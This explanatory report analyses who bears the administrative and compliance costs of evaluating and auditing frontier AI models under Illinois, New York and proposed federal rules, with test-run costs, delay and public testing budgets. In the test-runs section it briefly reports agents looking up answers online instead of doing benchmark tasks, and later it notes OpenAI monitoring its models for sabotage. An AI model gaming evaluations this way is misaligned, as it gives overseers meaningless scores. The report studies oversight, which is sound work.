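# Weighing administrative and compliance costs in audits and evaluations of frontier AI models

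## What is checked, and which costs fall on whom

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capabilities. The chatbots and software agents that leading AI companies sell run on these models. An unusually capable new model may also be able to help with harmful tasks, such as building a weapon or breaking into a computer network, so governments and companies have begun to check frontier models before and after release. These checks take weeks and require staff time and computing power. Governments and companies share the cost, and the rules of the oversight regime largely determine how much each pays.

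Definitions of a frontier model differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, so the threshold rises as the field advances. Legislators have preferred a fixed number. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning, and New York uses the same figure. The company that trains such a model is its developer.

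An evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Engineers might give a model a few hundred computer-intrusion tasks, count how many it completes, and then try to persuade it to do the ones it refused. An audit is an independent check of a developer's safety claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. An auditor of the same model would check whether the developer ran the intrusion tests it had promised, whether the published score matches the logs, and who approved the release. Audits often include evaluations, but while developers can evaluate their own models, an audit in this sense must be done by someone else. Brundage and colleagues also grade audits by how much confidence they give. Higher grades tend to cost more because the auditor has to verify more of what the developer says, and at the highest grade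 must be able to rule out deception as well as error.

The standard an auditor applies also affects the cost, since checking whether a developer followed its safety plan ought to be cheaper than judging whether the plan was adequate. In Illinois the auditor will ask whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which includes following its own published safety plan. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would keep a similar compliance audit and add a check for the very largest developers. An independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses, would judge whether their plans and safeguards are good enough.

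The recurring participants are the developer, outside evaluators, auditors and the regulator, and these roles can overlap. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are public bodies that act as outside evaluators and test models before release. The regulator in Illinois is the state's emergency management agency, and in New York it is an office within the Department of Financial Services.

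Much of this activity is still voluntary. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, described US federal policy in November 2026 as largely favouring voluntary, industry-led safeguards, with several bipartisan bills pending. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, has six sponsors, three from each party, and was referred to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The states have moved faster. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows in January 2027. On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state to act. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says it is the first to make developers hire an independent auditor, from January 2028.

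### The course of one release

A hypothetical company has more than $500 million in annual revenue, the Illinois threshold for a "large" frontier developer, and releases a new model in spring 2028.

The developer starts with its own tests. By then it must have published a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it tests for catastrophic risk, what results would count as dangerous and what it would do about them. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The developer's researchers run the tests on its own computers, and its managers weigh the results before they decide on release. The developer supplies every resource at this stage.

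Outsiders may then test the model. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties, but the act does not prescribe any particular outside test. A private evaluator supplies specialists, while the developer provides access to the model, computing power and engineers to answer questions. If a government institute does the testing, the public pays for the specialists, but the developer's engineers have just as much to do. Tests can also create more work for the developer. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-deployment testing by the British and American institutes that found safety issues, which the developers fixed before release.

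On or before the day it releases a model, the developer publishes a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer's technical staff and lawyers write the report. A developer that already publishes a system card, the long technical document that usually accompanies a new model, can include the required information there instead of writing a separate report.

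The audit follows a yearly schedule independent of model releases, so an auditor may not examine the new model until months after the public gets it. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes or copies, which protects trade secrets but presumably slows everyone down. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the state Attorney General.

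The regulator's staff must run a channel for incident reports, receive (normally every three months) and protect confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, and write an annual report from 2029. The act requires officials to review the incident reports that developers file. It does not require them to review audit reports, which they receive in redacted form and may follow up if they choose. The act would therefore allow an agency to spend almost nothing on audits or to hire people able to challenge an auditor.

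Follow-up depends on what has gone wrong. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. For violations such as failing to report an incident or to have the audit done, the Illinois General Assembly set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which the Attorney General must seek in court. Follow-up would require more work under the FRONTIER Act. An IVO would report at least every six months and recommend corrective actions, which would take time from the developer, the IVO and the federal government.

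### Administrative cost and compliance cost

Tax economists distinguish administrative cost, the resources a public authority uses to run the tax system, such as inspectors, computers and offices, from compliance cost, the resources taxpayers use to obey it, such as hours spent on forms and accountants' time. *Tax Avoidance, Evasion, and Administration* (Slemrod and Yitzhaki, 1999) cites an estimate of about 10 cents of private compliance cost per dollar of US income tax collected. The tax authority's spending was 0.6 cents per dollar across all the taxes it ran.

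For AI, administrative cost (A) is the resources a public body uses to run an oversight regime. Compliance cost (C) is the resources a developer uses to comply with the regime and demonstrate that it complies, beyond what it would have spent anyway.

Slemrod and Yitzhaki observe that administrative costs must pass through a budget, while compliance costs are hidden. If a government tracks only its own spending, it can hand a task to private firms and claim a saving, even if the firms spend as much on the task or more. In the release described above, the developer and its auditor do most of the work, and hardly any of it will appear as spending in Illinois's state accounts.

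European documents use the same words differently. In the European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox* (2025), "administrative costs" are the costs of meeting reporting, labelling, registration and similar information duties. Public authorities can have such costs too, but in practice the term mostly refers to firms' paperwork. "Enforcement costs" are what the regulator itself spends on monitoring, inspections and litigation, "adjustment costs" are the costs of changing how a business operates, and "charges" are fees and levies. So A corresponds roughly to the Commission's enforcement costs, and C to its adjustment and administrative costs together.

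Mistranslating "administrative costs" could reverse a finding, because when a European Commission document reports that these costs are lower, the regulator may well be spending more. The Commission warns of this and gives the example that if banks no longer had to report their large exposures, supervisors would have to collect the information themselves.

### What to count

A cost estimate can go badly wrong even with the terms straight, usually because it includes something that doesn't belong there.

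A resource cost is labour, computing power or time that is used up, whoever pays for it. A transfer moves money from one party to another without changing society's total resources. Slemrod and Yitzhaki illustrate the difference with tax enforcement, where auditors and their equipment are a resource cost and the fine a cheat pays is a transfer. AI laws also include transfers. Under Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, New York charges large frontier developers pro rata shares of what the state spends administering its AI law. Suppose, with invented figures, that the New York office spends $10 million a year and bills five developers $2 million each. The resource cost is $10 million. Adding the developers' payments to the office's spending would give $20 million, because it would count the same resources twice.

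The fee a developer pays a private auditor is different because it buys hours of skilled work that can't then be used for anything else. Those hours belong in C. Only the part of the fee above the real cost of the work is a transfer, though that part could be large if good auditors are scarce.

It also matters whether money is spent on proving that a model is safe or on making it safer. If an auditor finds that too many employees can copy a model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run it, then the hours worked by the auditor and by the staff who retrieved the access records are a cost of proving safety. Rebuilding the access system is a safety improvement. Both count towards C if the regime caused them, but spending on the repair protects the model directly, while spending on the audit provides information and perhaps some deterrence. A total that combines the two will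 make a thorough audit look worse than a cursory one, because the thorough audit leads to more repairs. Some costs belong to both categories. A test that reveals a weak safeguard gives outsiders evidence and is also the first step in the repair, so any division of its cost will be somewhat arbitrary.

Compliance costs exclude what a developer would have spent with no law at all. Leaving out this no-regulation baseline is probably the easiest way to exaggerate what a regime costs. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* acknowledges in its findings that the major developers already wrote and published safety frameworks voluntarily. For those companies, the duty to have one costs only whatever the law adds, such as a standard format or a fixed deadline. If a developer spends $20 million testing a model and would have spent $16 million regardless (both figures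 invented), the compliance cost is $4 million. A newcomer with no testing programme might face nearly the whole $20 million.

Nobody can observe the baseline, which is what firms would have done without the rule. The European Commission suggests asking the affected firms or outside experts, or looking at similar firms that the rule does not cover. But firms that dislike a rule have a reason to understate what they would have done anyway. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, and most are within reach of at least one state's law, which leaves few uncovered firms for comparison. The baseline can also change over time. If competition would have led a company to drop its voluntary tests by 2028, a law that keeps the tests going is responsible for their full cost and benefit.

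With several laws in force, the analyst has to say which baseline applies. Skadden advises developers to work out how an Illinois compliance programme can fit into the ones they may already have for California and New York. The Illinois act may add little more than the audit to what those two laws already require. The right figure for judging the cost of oversight as a whole is the larger, combined cost of all three laws, measured against no regulation.

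### Who bears the cost in the end

The party that first pays a cost may recover the money from someone else. Tax economists call the final distribution of a burden its incidence, and Slemrod and Yitzhaki set out the standard principles. Individual people ultimately bear every burden, because a company passes its costs on to its customers, owners and workers. Those who can most easily buy or sell elsewhere tend to avoid the burden. If every serious competitor has to undergo the same audit, they can all raise prices, and customers will bear much of the cost. If customers can switch to a rival outside the regime, the developer can't raise its prices and its investors take the loss. Taxpayers cover whatever the regulator does not recover in fees, and they also pay when a government department buys AI services at the higher price.

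The choice of who must pay for AI regulation can change behaviour, even if customers eventually cover most of the cost. In the textbook account, it makes no difference in the long run which side of a market is legally required to pay a tax, but Slemrod and Yitzhaki doubt that this holds when people can avoid the tax. The same doubt applies to AI levies. A charge on developers above a revenue threshold gives a company just below it a reason to stay there, whereas funding the regulator from general taxation does not.

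The table lists the main items. Its third column shows who a law or contract could require to pay, before any of the cost is passed on to others.

| Cost item | Who uses the resources | Who could have to pay | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tests, framework, transparency report | Developer | Developer | C, above the no-regulation baseline |
| Outside tests by a private evaluator | Evaluator; developer's engineers | Developer, government or a charity | C for the developer's share; A if a public body buys the tests |
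| Outside tests by a public institute | Institute; developer's engineers | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | A for the institute; C for any extra work the regime causes the developer |
| Annual audit | Auditor; developer's staff | Developer, as in Illinois, or a common fund | C, or A if a public body buys the audit |
| Regulator's review and enforcement | Public agency | Taxpayers, or developers through pro rata charges | A |
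| Repairs after a bad finding | Developer | Developer | C if the regime caused them, but as safety spending rather than overhead |
| Regulator's fees and penalties | Nobody, apart from the work of collecting them | Developer | Transfer |

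## What evaluations and audits cost developers

No frontier developer appears to have published what it spends on evaluations and audits. Any estimate of the total has to draw on academic test runs, official estimates for other rules and companies' occasional remarks, which cover some costs much better than others. Researchers have published detailed costs for running tests on computers, but no auditor's fee for a frontier developer seems to be public, and the first audits that Illinois requires are more than a year away.

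How often a cost recurs matters as much as its size, because developers now release new models every few months. A developer can build its testing software once and use it for years, but it has to rerun the tests for each new model and after any change that could affect the results.

| Item | Paid mostly once | Comes back with |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | Software that runs and scores the tests | Every model, and every rerun after a fix |
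| Staff who get the best performance out of a model | Reusable tools | Every model |
| Human experts for comparison | The first set of human scores | New or harder tasks |
| Laboratory trials | Study design and approvals | Any model able enough to change the answer |
| Secure access for outsiders | Rooms, accounts and access controls | Every outside test and audit |
| Auditors' charges | The auditor's time learning how the company works | Every year, in Illinois |
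| Legal work and reporting | Reading the law, writing the first framework | Every release, incident and yearly review |
| Delay | Nothing | Every model that has to wait for a result |

### Test runs

The best cost data are for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 each.

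The leaderboard has since grown to 29,923 runs and 54 models, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026). *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median of roughly $800 in fees for testing one agent on eight benchmarks from the leaderboard. Many combinations of model, benchmark and supporting software remain untested because of the expense.

Longer tasks cost far more. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 77 tasks, with up to three hours for each. Running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the full set once cost about $30,581, or $397 a task, which is more than 200 times the cost of the average run on the older leaderboard. The cheapest model, Tencent's Hunyuan hy4, cost about $285 for the set. GPT-6 Astra also scored highest, and frontier developers have to test the strongest models.

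An agent resends its growing history to the model at every step, so the last hour is the most expensive. Across all the models, the third hour took 51% of the spending and produced 21% of the solved tasks, while the first took 18% and produced 58%. Stopping after an hour would therefore have saved most of the money. It would have made little difference to GPT-6 Astra, which solved 34 of its 36 tasks within the hour, but Hunyuan hy4 would have dropped from fourth place to ninth. Underestimating a model this way is a serious error in a safety test, because a model that needs two and a half hours to break into a network can still break into it. Li and colleagues chose the three-hour limit because of cost, and it may also be too short.

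These bills may overstate a developer's costs. Li and colleagues used public list prices and ignored the discount that providers give for text a model has already processed, so even an ordinary customer might pay less. A developer testing its own model uses its own machine time instead of paying list price, and that time costs little if the machines would otherwise be idle. If customers are waiting for the same machines, the cost could rise towards the list price.

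However, the $30,581 covered only one attempt at each task. A serious safety test would repeat the attempts, vary the tools and settings, and start again if engineers changed the model. Ten passes would cost about $306,000 at list price. These tests also measure general ability, and a set of tests for dangerous capabilities might be shorter or much longer. There seems to be no public cost figure for such a set.

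Grading the answers also costs money. *LongSearchEval* (2026) tests how well models search the web. At the paper's upper estimate of prices, collecting the runs cost about $1,812 and scoring them with other AI models cost about $1,131, or 38% of the total. Human specialists would presumably cost more than AI judges, but a developer may need them where a wrong score could let a dangerous model pass.

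Mistakes make evaluations more expensive. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent a significant amount on one set of runs when they found that some test data had leaked into the agent's instructions, and they had to discard the results. Using automated log analysis, they also found agents looking up the answers online instead of doing the tasks. A developer that skipped these checks would save money but risk reporting a meaningless score.

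### Staff, experts and laboratories

Someone has to get the model to do its best, a task evaluators call elicitation. It involves writing instructions, supplying tools and adjusting the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and tracks its work. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. Staff have to try different setups and read what the model did, because turning every setting up doesn't always help. Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their runs.

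Set-up work is easier to measure than elicitation. Preparing a single benchmark could take one person a week before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software that cut the time to hours. No comparable figure seems to exist for elicitation at a frontier developer. Elicitation is probably one of the larger recurring costs, because the people who do it well could otherwise be improving the next model.

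A model's score of 60% on a set of laboratory questions means little without a trained biologist's score for comparison, so the developer hires experts to answer the same questions. It can reuse the experts' scores for later models until the models get nearly everything right and the questions need replacing. The developer then has to hire experts again, and harder questions probably require more senior ones.

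Trials with human subjects are the slowest tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI models helped 153 novices with biology tasks in a real laboratory. If each participant spent 40 hours at $30 an hour (both figures invented), their time alone would cost about $184,000, before supervisors, supplies or laboratory space. A later trial could perhaps reuse the results from participants who worked without AI, but it would need new participants to test the new model. The trial measured models from mid-2025, and the results came out in February 2026. A developer that wanted such evidence before each release would have to wait months.

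### Access, auditors and paperwork

Developers have to give outside auditors and evaluators secure access. An auditor who reads internal documents on the developer's premises needs a room, an account with the right permissions and someone to answer questions. Evaluators may also need a version of the model without its usual safeguards, which the developer has to protect from theft. The first visit should be the most expensive because later visitors can use the same arrangements, but engineers have to spend time with every visitor. No developer appears to have quantified these costs.

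Auditors' charges depend on their hours and hourly rates, and both are guesses at present. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, gives market rates for other kinds of work, including $148 an hour for cybersecurity consultants and $395 for front-end engineers. A hypothetical 5,000-hour audit would cost $740,000 at the lower rate and nearly $2 million at the higher. People who can judge a frontier developer's safety work are scarcer than either group, so the actual rate could be higher.

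Much of the paperwork already exists. OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework voluntarily, and in 2026 it added the *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal obligations such as those in the EU's AI Act. OpenAI acknowledges that the two overlap. Only the extra work belongs in the compliance cost (C). There is some extra work because the older framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't rely on the legal computing thresholds, so staff have to maintain two documents and keep them consistent.

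The burden could grow if developers documented training runs as well as releases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The aim is something close to a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those that aviation and nuclear engineers write. A company may do many such runs for each model it sells. While the practice stays voluntary, its cost is not counted in C.

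### Published estimates, and where they mislead

Two European figures, 17% and €400,000, often appear in arguments about the cost of AI regulation. Both go back to a 2021 study that Andrea Renda and colleagues prepared for the European Commission while it drafted the AI Act. They estimated the cost of complying with the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The proposal then had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so neither figure measures what a frontier developer pays.

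Renda and colleagues calculated the 17% by adding up the cost of each proposed requirement for one system, about €29,000 in total, and dividing by an assumed development cost of €170,000. The estimate is for a firm that doesn't already do any of the required work. Applying the percentage to frontier models would greatly overstate the cost. For a hypothetical model that cost $1 billion to develop, 17% would be $170 million, but documenting an expensive model doesn't take thousands of times as many hours as documenting a cheap one.

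The €400,000 is mostly a one-off cost. It combines the top estimate for setting up a quality management system from scratch, €330,000, with about €71,000 for running it for a year. A firm that already has such a system would pay much less, and one with several AI products could spread the cost across them, so the total is not the cost per AI system.

California's estimate for a privacy rule that requires businesses to assess the risks of some uses of personal information also multiplies hours by wages. After talking to people in industry, the state's economists allowed 120 hours for the first year at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business. The hourly rate is the simple average of three wages: $25.91 for office staff, $42.67 for compliance officers and $100.61 for lawyers. The estimate therefore assumes, in effect, that each group does a third of the work. If lawyers did all of it, the cost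 would be about $12,000.

The state total is shakier because the economists didn't know how many of the 52,326 businesses covered by the privacy law would have to make the assessment. They calculated the cost for a quarter, a half and all of them, and averaged the three to get about $207 million. Rinehart objects to the averaging, with good reason. The average depends on which scenarios the economists happened to choose, not on a best guess about how many businesses would have to make the assessment.

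We can learn little about frontier models from any of this, because the 120 hours are for assessing how a business handles personal data and include no testing of a model's dangerous capabilities. At list price, $6,768 would cover running GPT-6 Astra on about 17 of the 77 tasks that Li and colleagues used.

Rinehart uses the Californian figures to estimate ten-year costs for AI legislation, because bills in other states have borrowed the same provisions. The estimates are $4 billion to $7 billion for the risk assessments and $18 billion to $28 billion for the rules on automated decisions. Both ranges look about ten times too high. Rinehart quotes risk assessment costs of $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year. At Rinehart's 2% discount rate, these add up to roughly $0.45 billion to $0.7 billion over ten years. The same calculation for automated decisions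 gives $1.8 billion to $2.8 billion. A misplaced decimal point seems the most likely explanation, and Rinehart's higher scenario for the risk assessments, in which every business has to comply, appears to contain the same error.

Another of Rinehart's examples is much closer to frontier AI. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, proposed that companies with advanced models or very large computing clusters report to it every quarter. It expected between zero and 15 companies to report and estimated that this would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Rinehart divides by 15 to get 333 hours per company. With five companies, the same total would mean 1,000 hours each, so the per-company figure depends on a guess about how many would report. The estimate also covers only the reporting itself, not any testing a developer does to have something to report.

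Industry groups told the bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low. One executive estimated the annual cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company, but the executive's own company helps shops accept cryptocurrency and presumably has no frontier model to report on. An agency that wants a rule has a reason to underestimate its burden, and companies that oppose the rule may exaggerate for the same kind of reason. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, has found one paperwork estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

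Rinehart also tried a new method, asking three chatbots to play compliance officers and estimate the hours. For the reporting rule, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours in the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. The official estimate was 333. Rinehart takes the chatbots' generally higher answers as a sign that agencies underestimate compliance burdens, but a few prompts are weak evidence for that. The answers differ by a factor of four, one is below the official figure, and they may reflect years of complaints about red tape in the training data. A better test would be to have the chatbots estimate the hours for an old rule and compare their answers with the hours firms later recorded.

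### Set against developers' spending

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, made public in October 2026, shows revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and nearly $9 billion in spending on computing and infrastructure, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The computing and infrastructure spending works out to about $50 million a day. At that rate, less than a minute of spending equals the $30,581 list-price bill for testing GPT-6 Astra on the 77 long tasks. A thousand such passes would cost about $31 million, or a third of 1% of the half-year's computing and infrastructure spending.

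For the largest developers, staff time is harder to dismiss as a cost than money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), cites a headcount of about 5,300 from the company's filing. If 100 of those people (an invented number) worked full time on evaluations and audits, that would be about 2% of the workforce, and some of them would be hard to replace. So money is unlikely to limit testing at the largest developers. A smaller developer would have to pay about as much from far less revenue.

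Some safety measures cost far more than testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's models during training and internal use for signs of unauthorized access, data theft or sabotage. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run those models. If a developer spent a hypothetical $1 billion on that computing power, monitoring would add about $200 million, several times the cost of the thousand test passes.

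An estimate of what oversight costs frontier developers could range from almost nothing to a heavy burden, depending on how much of that money the analyst counts. At present the money belongs outside C, because OpenAI introduced the monitoring after a security incident and no law required it to.

### Delay

OpenAI has provided the clearest evidence that caution slows a developer down. In August 2026 it said that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no dollar figure. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that stricter requirements were slowing releases. By then OpenAI had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

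These were the company's own decisions, so most of the delay would have happened without regulation. The yearly Illinois audit won't hold up a release. A law that required a satisfactory outside test before release could, but the delay would only be the time between when everything else is ready and when the result arrives. That would be shorter than the test itself if the developer could finish other work in the meantime.

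A delay could easily cost a developer more than all its tests do. Anthropic took in about $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $183 million a day. If a two-week delay to a new model reduced sales over those weeks by 5%, a figure assumed for illustration, the company would lose about $128 million in revenue. The assumed drop is small because existing models would keep selling. The loss in profit would be smaller than the loss in revenue because the company wouldn't pay to serve those customers.

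Society may lose much less than the developer does, because some customers buy from rivals instead. Let R be the revenue the developer loses, m the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, and d the share of the lost sales that rivals pick up. The developer loses mR in profit. If rivals earn the same margin, they gain mdR, and the industry loses m(1 − d)R. With R at $128 million and invented values of one half for m and four fifths for d, the developer loses $64 million, its rivals gain about $51 million and the industry loses about $13 million. Counting the full $64 million as a social cost would leave out the rivals' gain.

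Delays also harm customers. Some switch to a rival's model, which may suit them less well, and others have to wait. If the delayed model would have been much more useful than anything on sale, their losses could be large, and society could lose more than the developer does. A hospital or research group, for example, may gain far more from a better model than it pays for it.

When a delay applies to every developer, customers can't switch to a rival's newer model, so d falls. Each developer then has less to fear from its competitors, but more of its loss is also a loss to society. A common rule can therefore be easier for developers to accept than a pause by one of them, even if it costs society more. A developer outside the rule, perhaps in another country, would still take customers from those inside it.

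Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing work on its most capable models in September as a reason for common standards. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. The competitive loss is real, but a leading company might also welcome a common standard because it would slow down rivals who were catching up.

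A pause in training also delays every later model, a cost that sales figures don't capture. The developer's machines may still be in use during the pause. OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority in moving to its newly secured systems, so some of the computing power went to other work. Anthropic has to pay for much of its future computing power whether it uses it or not, so those payments are not a cost of delay. The cost is the value of the work the machines would have done, minus the value of what they do instead. Estimating it requires knowing what the developer had planned for those weeks and when it would otherwise have released the model, and OpenAI has given neither in its accounts of the pauses.

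## What oversight costs public bodies

Administrative cost (A) is easy to misread, even in a published budget, because AI oversight involves very different work at different public bodies. Some test models themselves, while others mostly collect reports.

A regulator with a full set of duties has to write rules and defend them if a company sues. It needs experts, as well as rooms and computer systems secure enough for unreleased models and trade secrets. Its staff read what developers submit and may run their own tests. If private auditors do the checking, the government still has to judge whether they are competent. Enforcement is probably the hardest item to budget for, because years could pass without a case, and then one lawsuit against a rich developer could occupy a whole team of lawyers. Some of that cost may not appear in the regulator's budget, since attorneys general would bring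 the cases in Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act.

### One office's bill

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, has published unusually detailed cost figures. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the government has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests about $16.1 million on top of the center's $11 million base.

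| What the extra money would buy | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 3.7 | 23% |
| Staff benefits | 1.4 | 9% |
| Research contracts | 3.0 | 18% |
| Other bought-in services | 2.7 | 17% |
| Equipment and its upkeep | 2.2 | 14% |
| Communications and utilities | 1.9 | 12% |
| Grants | 0.8 | 5% |
| Supplies, travel and printing | 0.4 | 2% |

The request covers 34 new posts, mostly for scientists, engineers and computer specialists paid $143,913 or $169,279 a year. NIST budgeted for only 25 full-time workers in the first year because it expects posts to be vacant for part of that year. Pay and benefits come to about $203,000 per worker, and all other costs to about $439,000 per worker, so an estimate based on salaries alone would leave out more than two thirds of the total. The request has no separate line for computing power, which is presumably spread across equipment, utilities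 and services.

Other budgets may also support the center's work. In the same request, NIST proposed to cut its biotechnology programme by $20.4 million and its cybersecurity programme by $4.5 million. The center tests models for biological and cyber threats, so it may have to pay for help it could once get from colleagues.

### A standing office and one more test

Much of an oversight office's cost doesn't depend on how many models it checks. If F is the yearly cost of having a competent office at all, v is the extra cost of each test or audit, and n is the number it handles in a year, then the office's total yearly cost is A = F + vn.

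NIST's forecasts don't yield plausible values for both F and v. The center would publish eight test reports on frontier models in 2027 with the extra money, and four without it. Its funding would be $27 million in the first case and $11 million in the second, so the four additional reports would cost $16 million, which makes v $4 million. At that rate, the four reports published without the extra money would also cost $16 million. That is more than the whole $11 million base, so F would have to be minus $5 million.

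The larger office can't simply be the smaller one running more tests, because that would imply a negative fixed cost. It would also study Chinese models and track AI progress around the world, and its reports might be more thorough. The gap in output widens by 2029, when the larger office would produce 12 reports and the smaller one five. If the increase stayed at $16.1 million a year, the 31 extra reports over five years would cost about $2.6 million each, including the other work. Machine time may account for little of that, since running GPT-6 Astra through the long tasks cost only about $31,000.

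Suppose instead that F is $15 million and v is $500,000, both invented. An office that handles five audits a year costs $17.5 million, or $3.5 million an audit. With 20 audits the average falls to $1.25 million, although one more audit still costs $500,000 and dropping one saves only that amount. There are few frontier developers, so a specialist office will probably always look expensive per audit.

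The cost can also jump when an office starts testing in a new field. An office that has only tested models' hacking skills may be able to add another such test cheaply, but its first laboratory trial in biology could require new staff, premises and approvals.

### What governments get for their money

The UK AI Security Institute is the largest public tester with a recent published budget. Brundage and colleagues put that budget at £66 million a year in January 2026, and Mint's *AI oversight* gives about the same figure. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* puts the 2025 settlement that funds it at £240 million, which would last a little over three and a half years at that rate. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million. If that were spread over three years, a period assumed here for illustration, the annual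 budget would rise to about £106 million.

The British science and technology department (DSIT, 2026) reported in July that the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. Dividing the budget by the number of models would give a poor estimate of the cost of testing each one, because the institute also does research, builds testing software that others use and advises ministers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has recruited leading specialists despite paying less than private companies.

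The institute has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* recounts reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. By October the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other new models under voluntary agreements. If access had stopped for longer, Britain would still have been paying for the staff and computers, and the ability to test that F bought would have been worth much less without models to test.

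The American center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). NIST's starting point for 2027 is slightly higher, at $11 million, and the $27 million is a request that Congress doesn't have to grant. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in January that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported.

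The center has problems besides funding. In April it lost a new director within days, and the replacement resigned a few months later. It has also stopped publishing its research. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that three senior officials were to move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. NIST's forecast of eight published reports depends on the center being allowed to publish them, which a larger budget cannot guarantee.

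The EU's AI Office supervises compliance with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it can request documents and evaluate models itself. The European Commission, which it belongs to, can fine developers. The Commission put the office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, but that total includes work on research and industrial policy, so fewer people oversee frontier models.

State costs are harder to isolate because the agencies have many other duties. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports. The New York department also supervises banks and insurers, and the Illinois agency also manages other emergencies. Their AI work is mainly receiving and reviewing information, which needs far less equipment than testing. Five reviewers, a number chosen only for illustration, would cost about $1 million a year with benefits at NIST's lower scientific salary,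 excluding the cost of lawyers and secure computer systems.

### Two bills, with and without a budget

In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It proposed giving the American center $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), and letting it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. That sum would support roughly 155 additional full-time workers at NIST's first-year cost of about $642,000 each. The $100 million was an authorization, which permits spending up to a limit, and Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately.

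The same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would give similar duties to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, an office whose only basis is a mention in the bill's definitions. The bill as introduced authorizes no appropriation and grants no special hiring powers. Its fees would cover only the cost of registering developers.

The text before the U.S. House of Representatives would give this office 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of regulations, covering safety frameworks, the licensing of independent verification organizations (IVOs), and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. The office would also have to set up two confidential reporting channels in that time, one for incidents and one for catastrophic risks. Under the usual federal procedure, it would have to publish each regulation in draft and consider public comments before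 finishing it. A well-staffed agency might struggle to do that in six months, and this one would have to do it while hiring its first employees.

The work would continue after 180 days. Officials would have to review every incident and risk report that a developer files through those channels, re-examine the framework rules each year and reconsider the coverage thresholds every two years. Before licensing an IVO, the Under Secretary would have to find that every element of its testing plan is adequate. Making that judgement takes much the same expertise as writing the plan, so the government would still need its own experts even if private bodies ran the tests.

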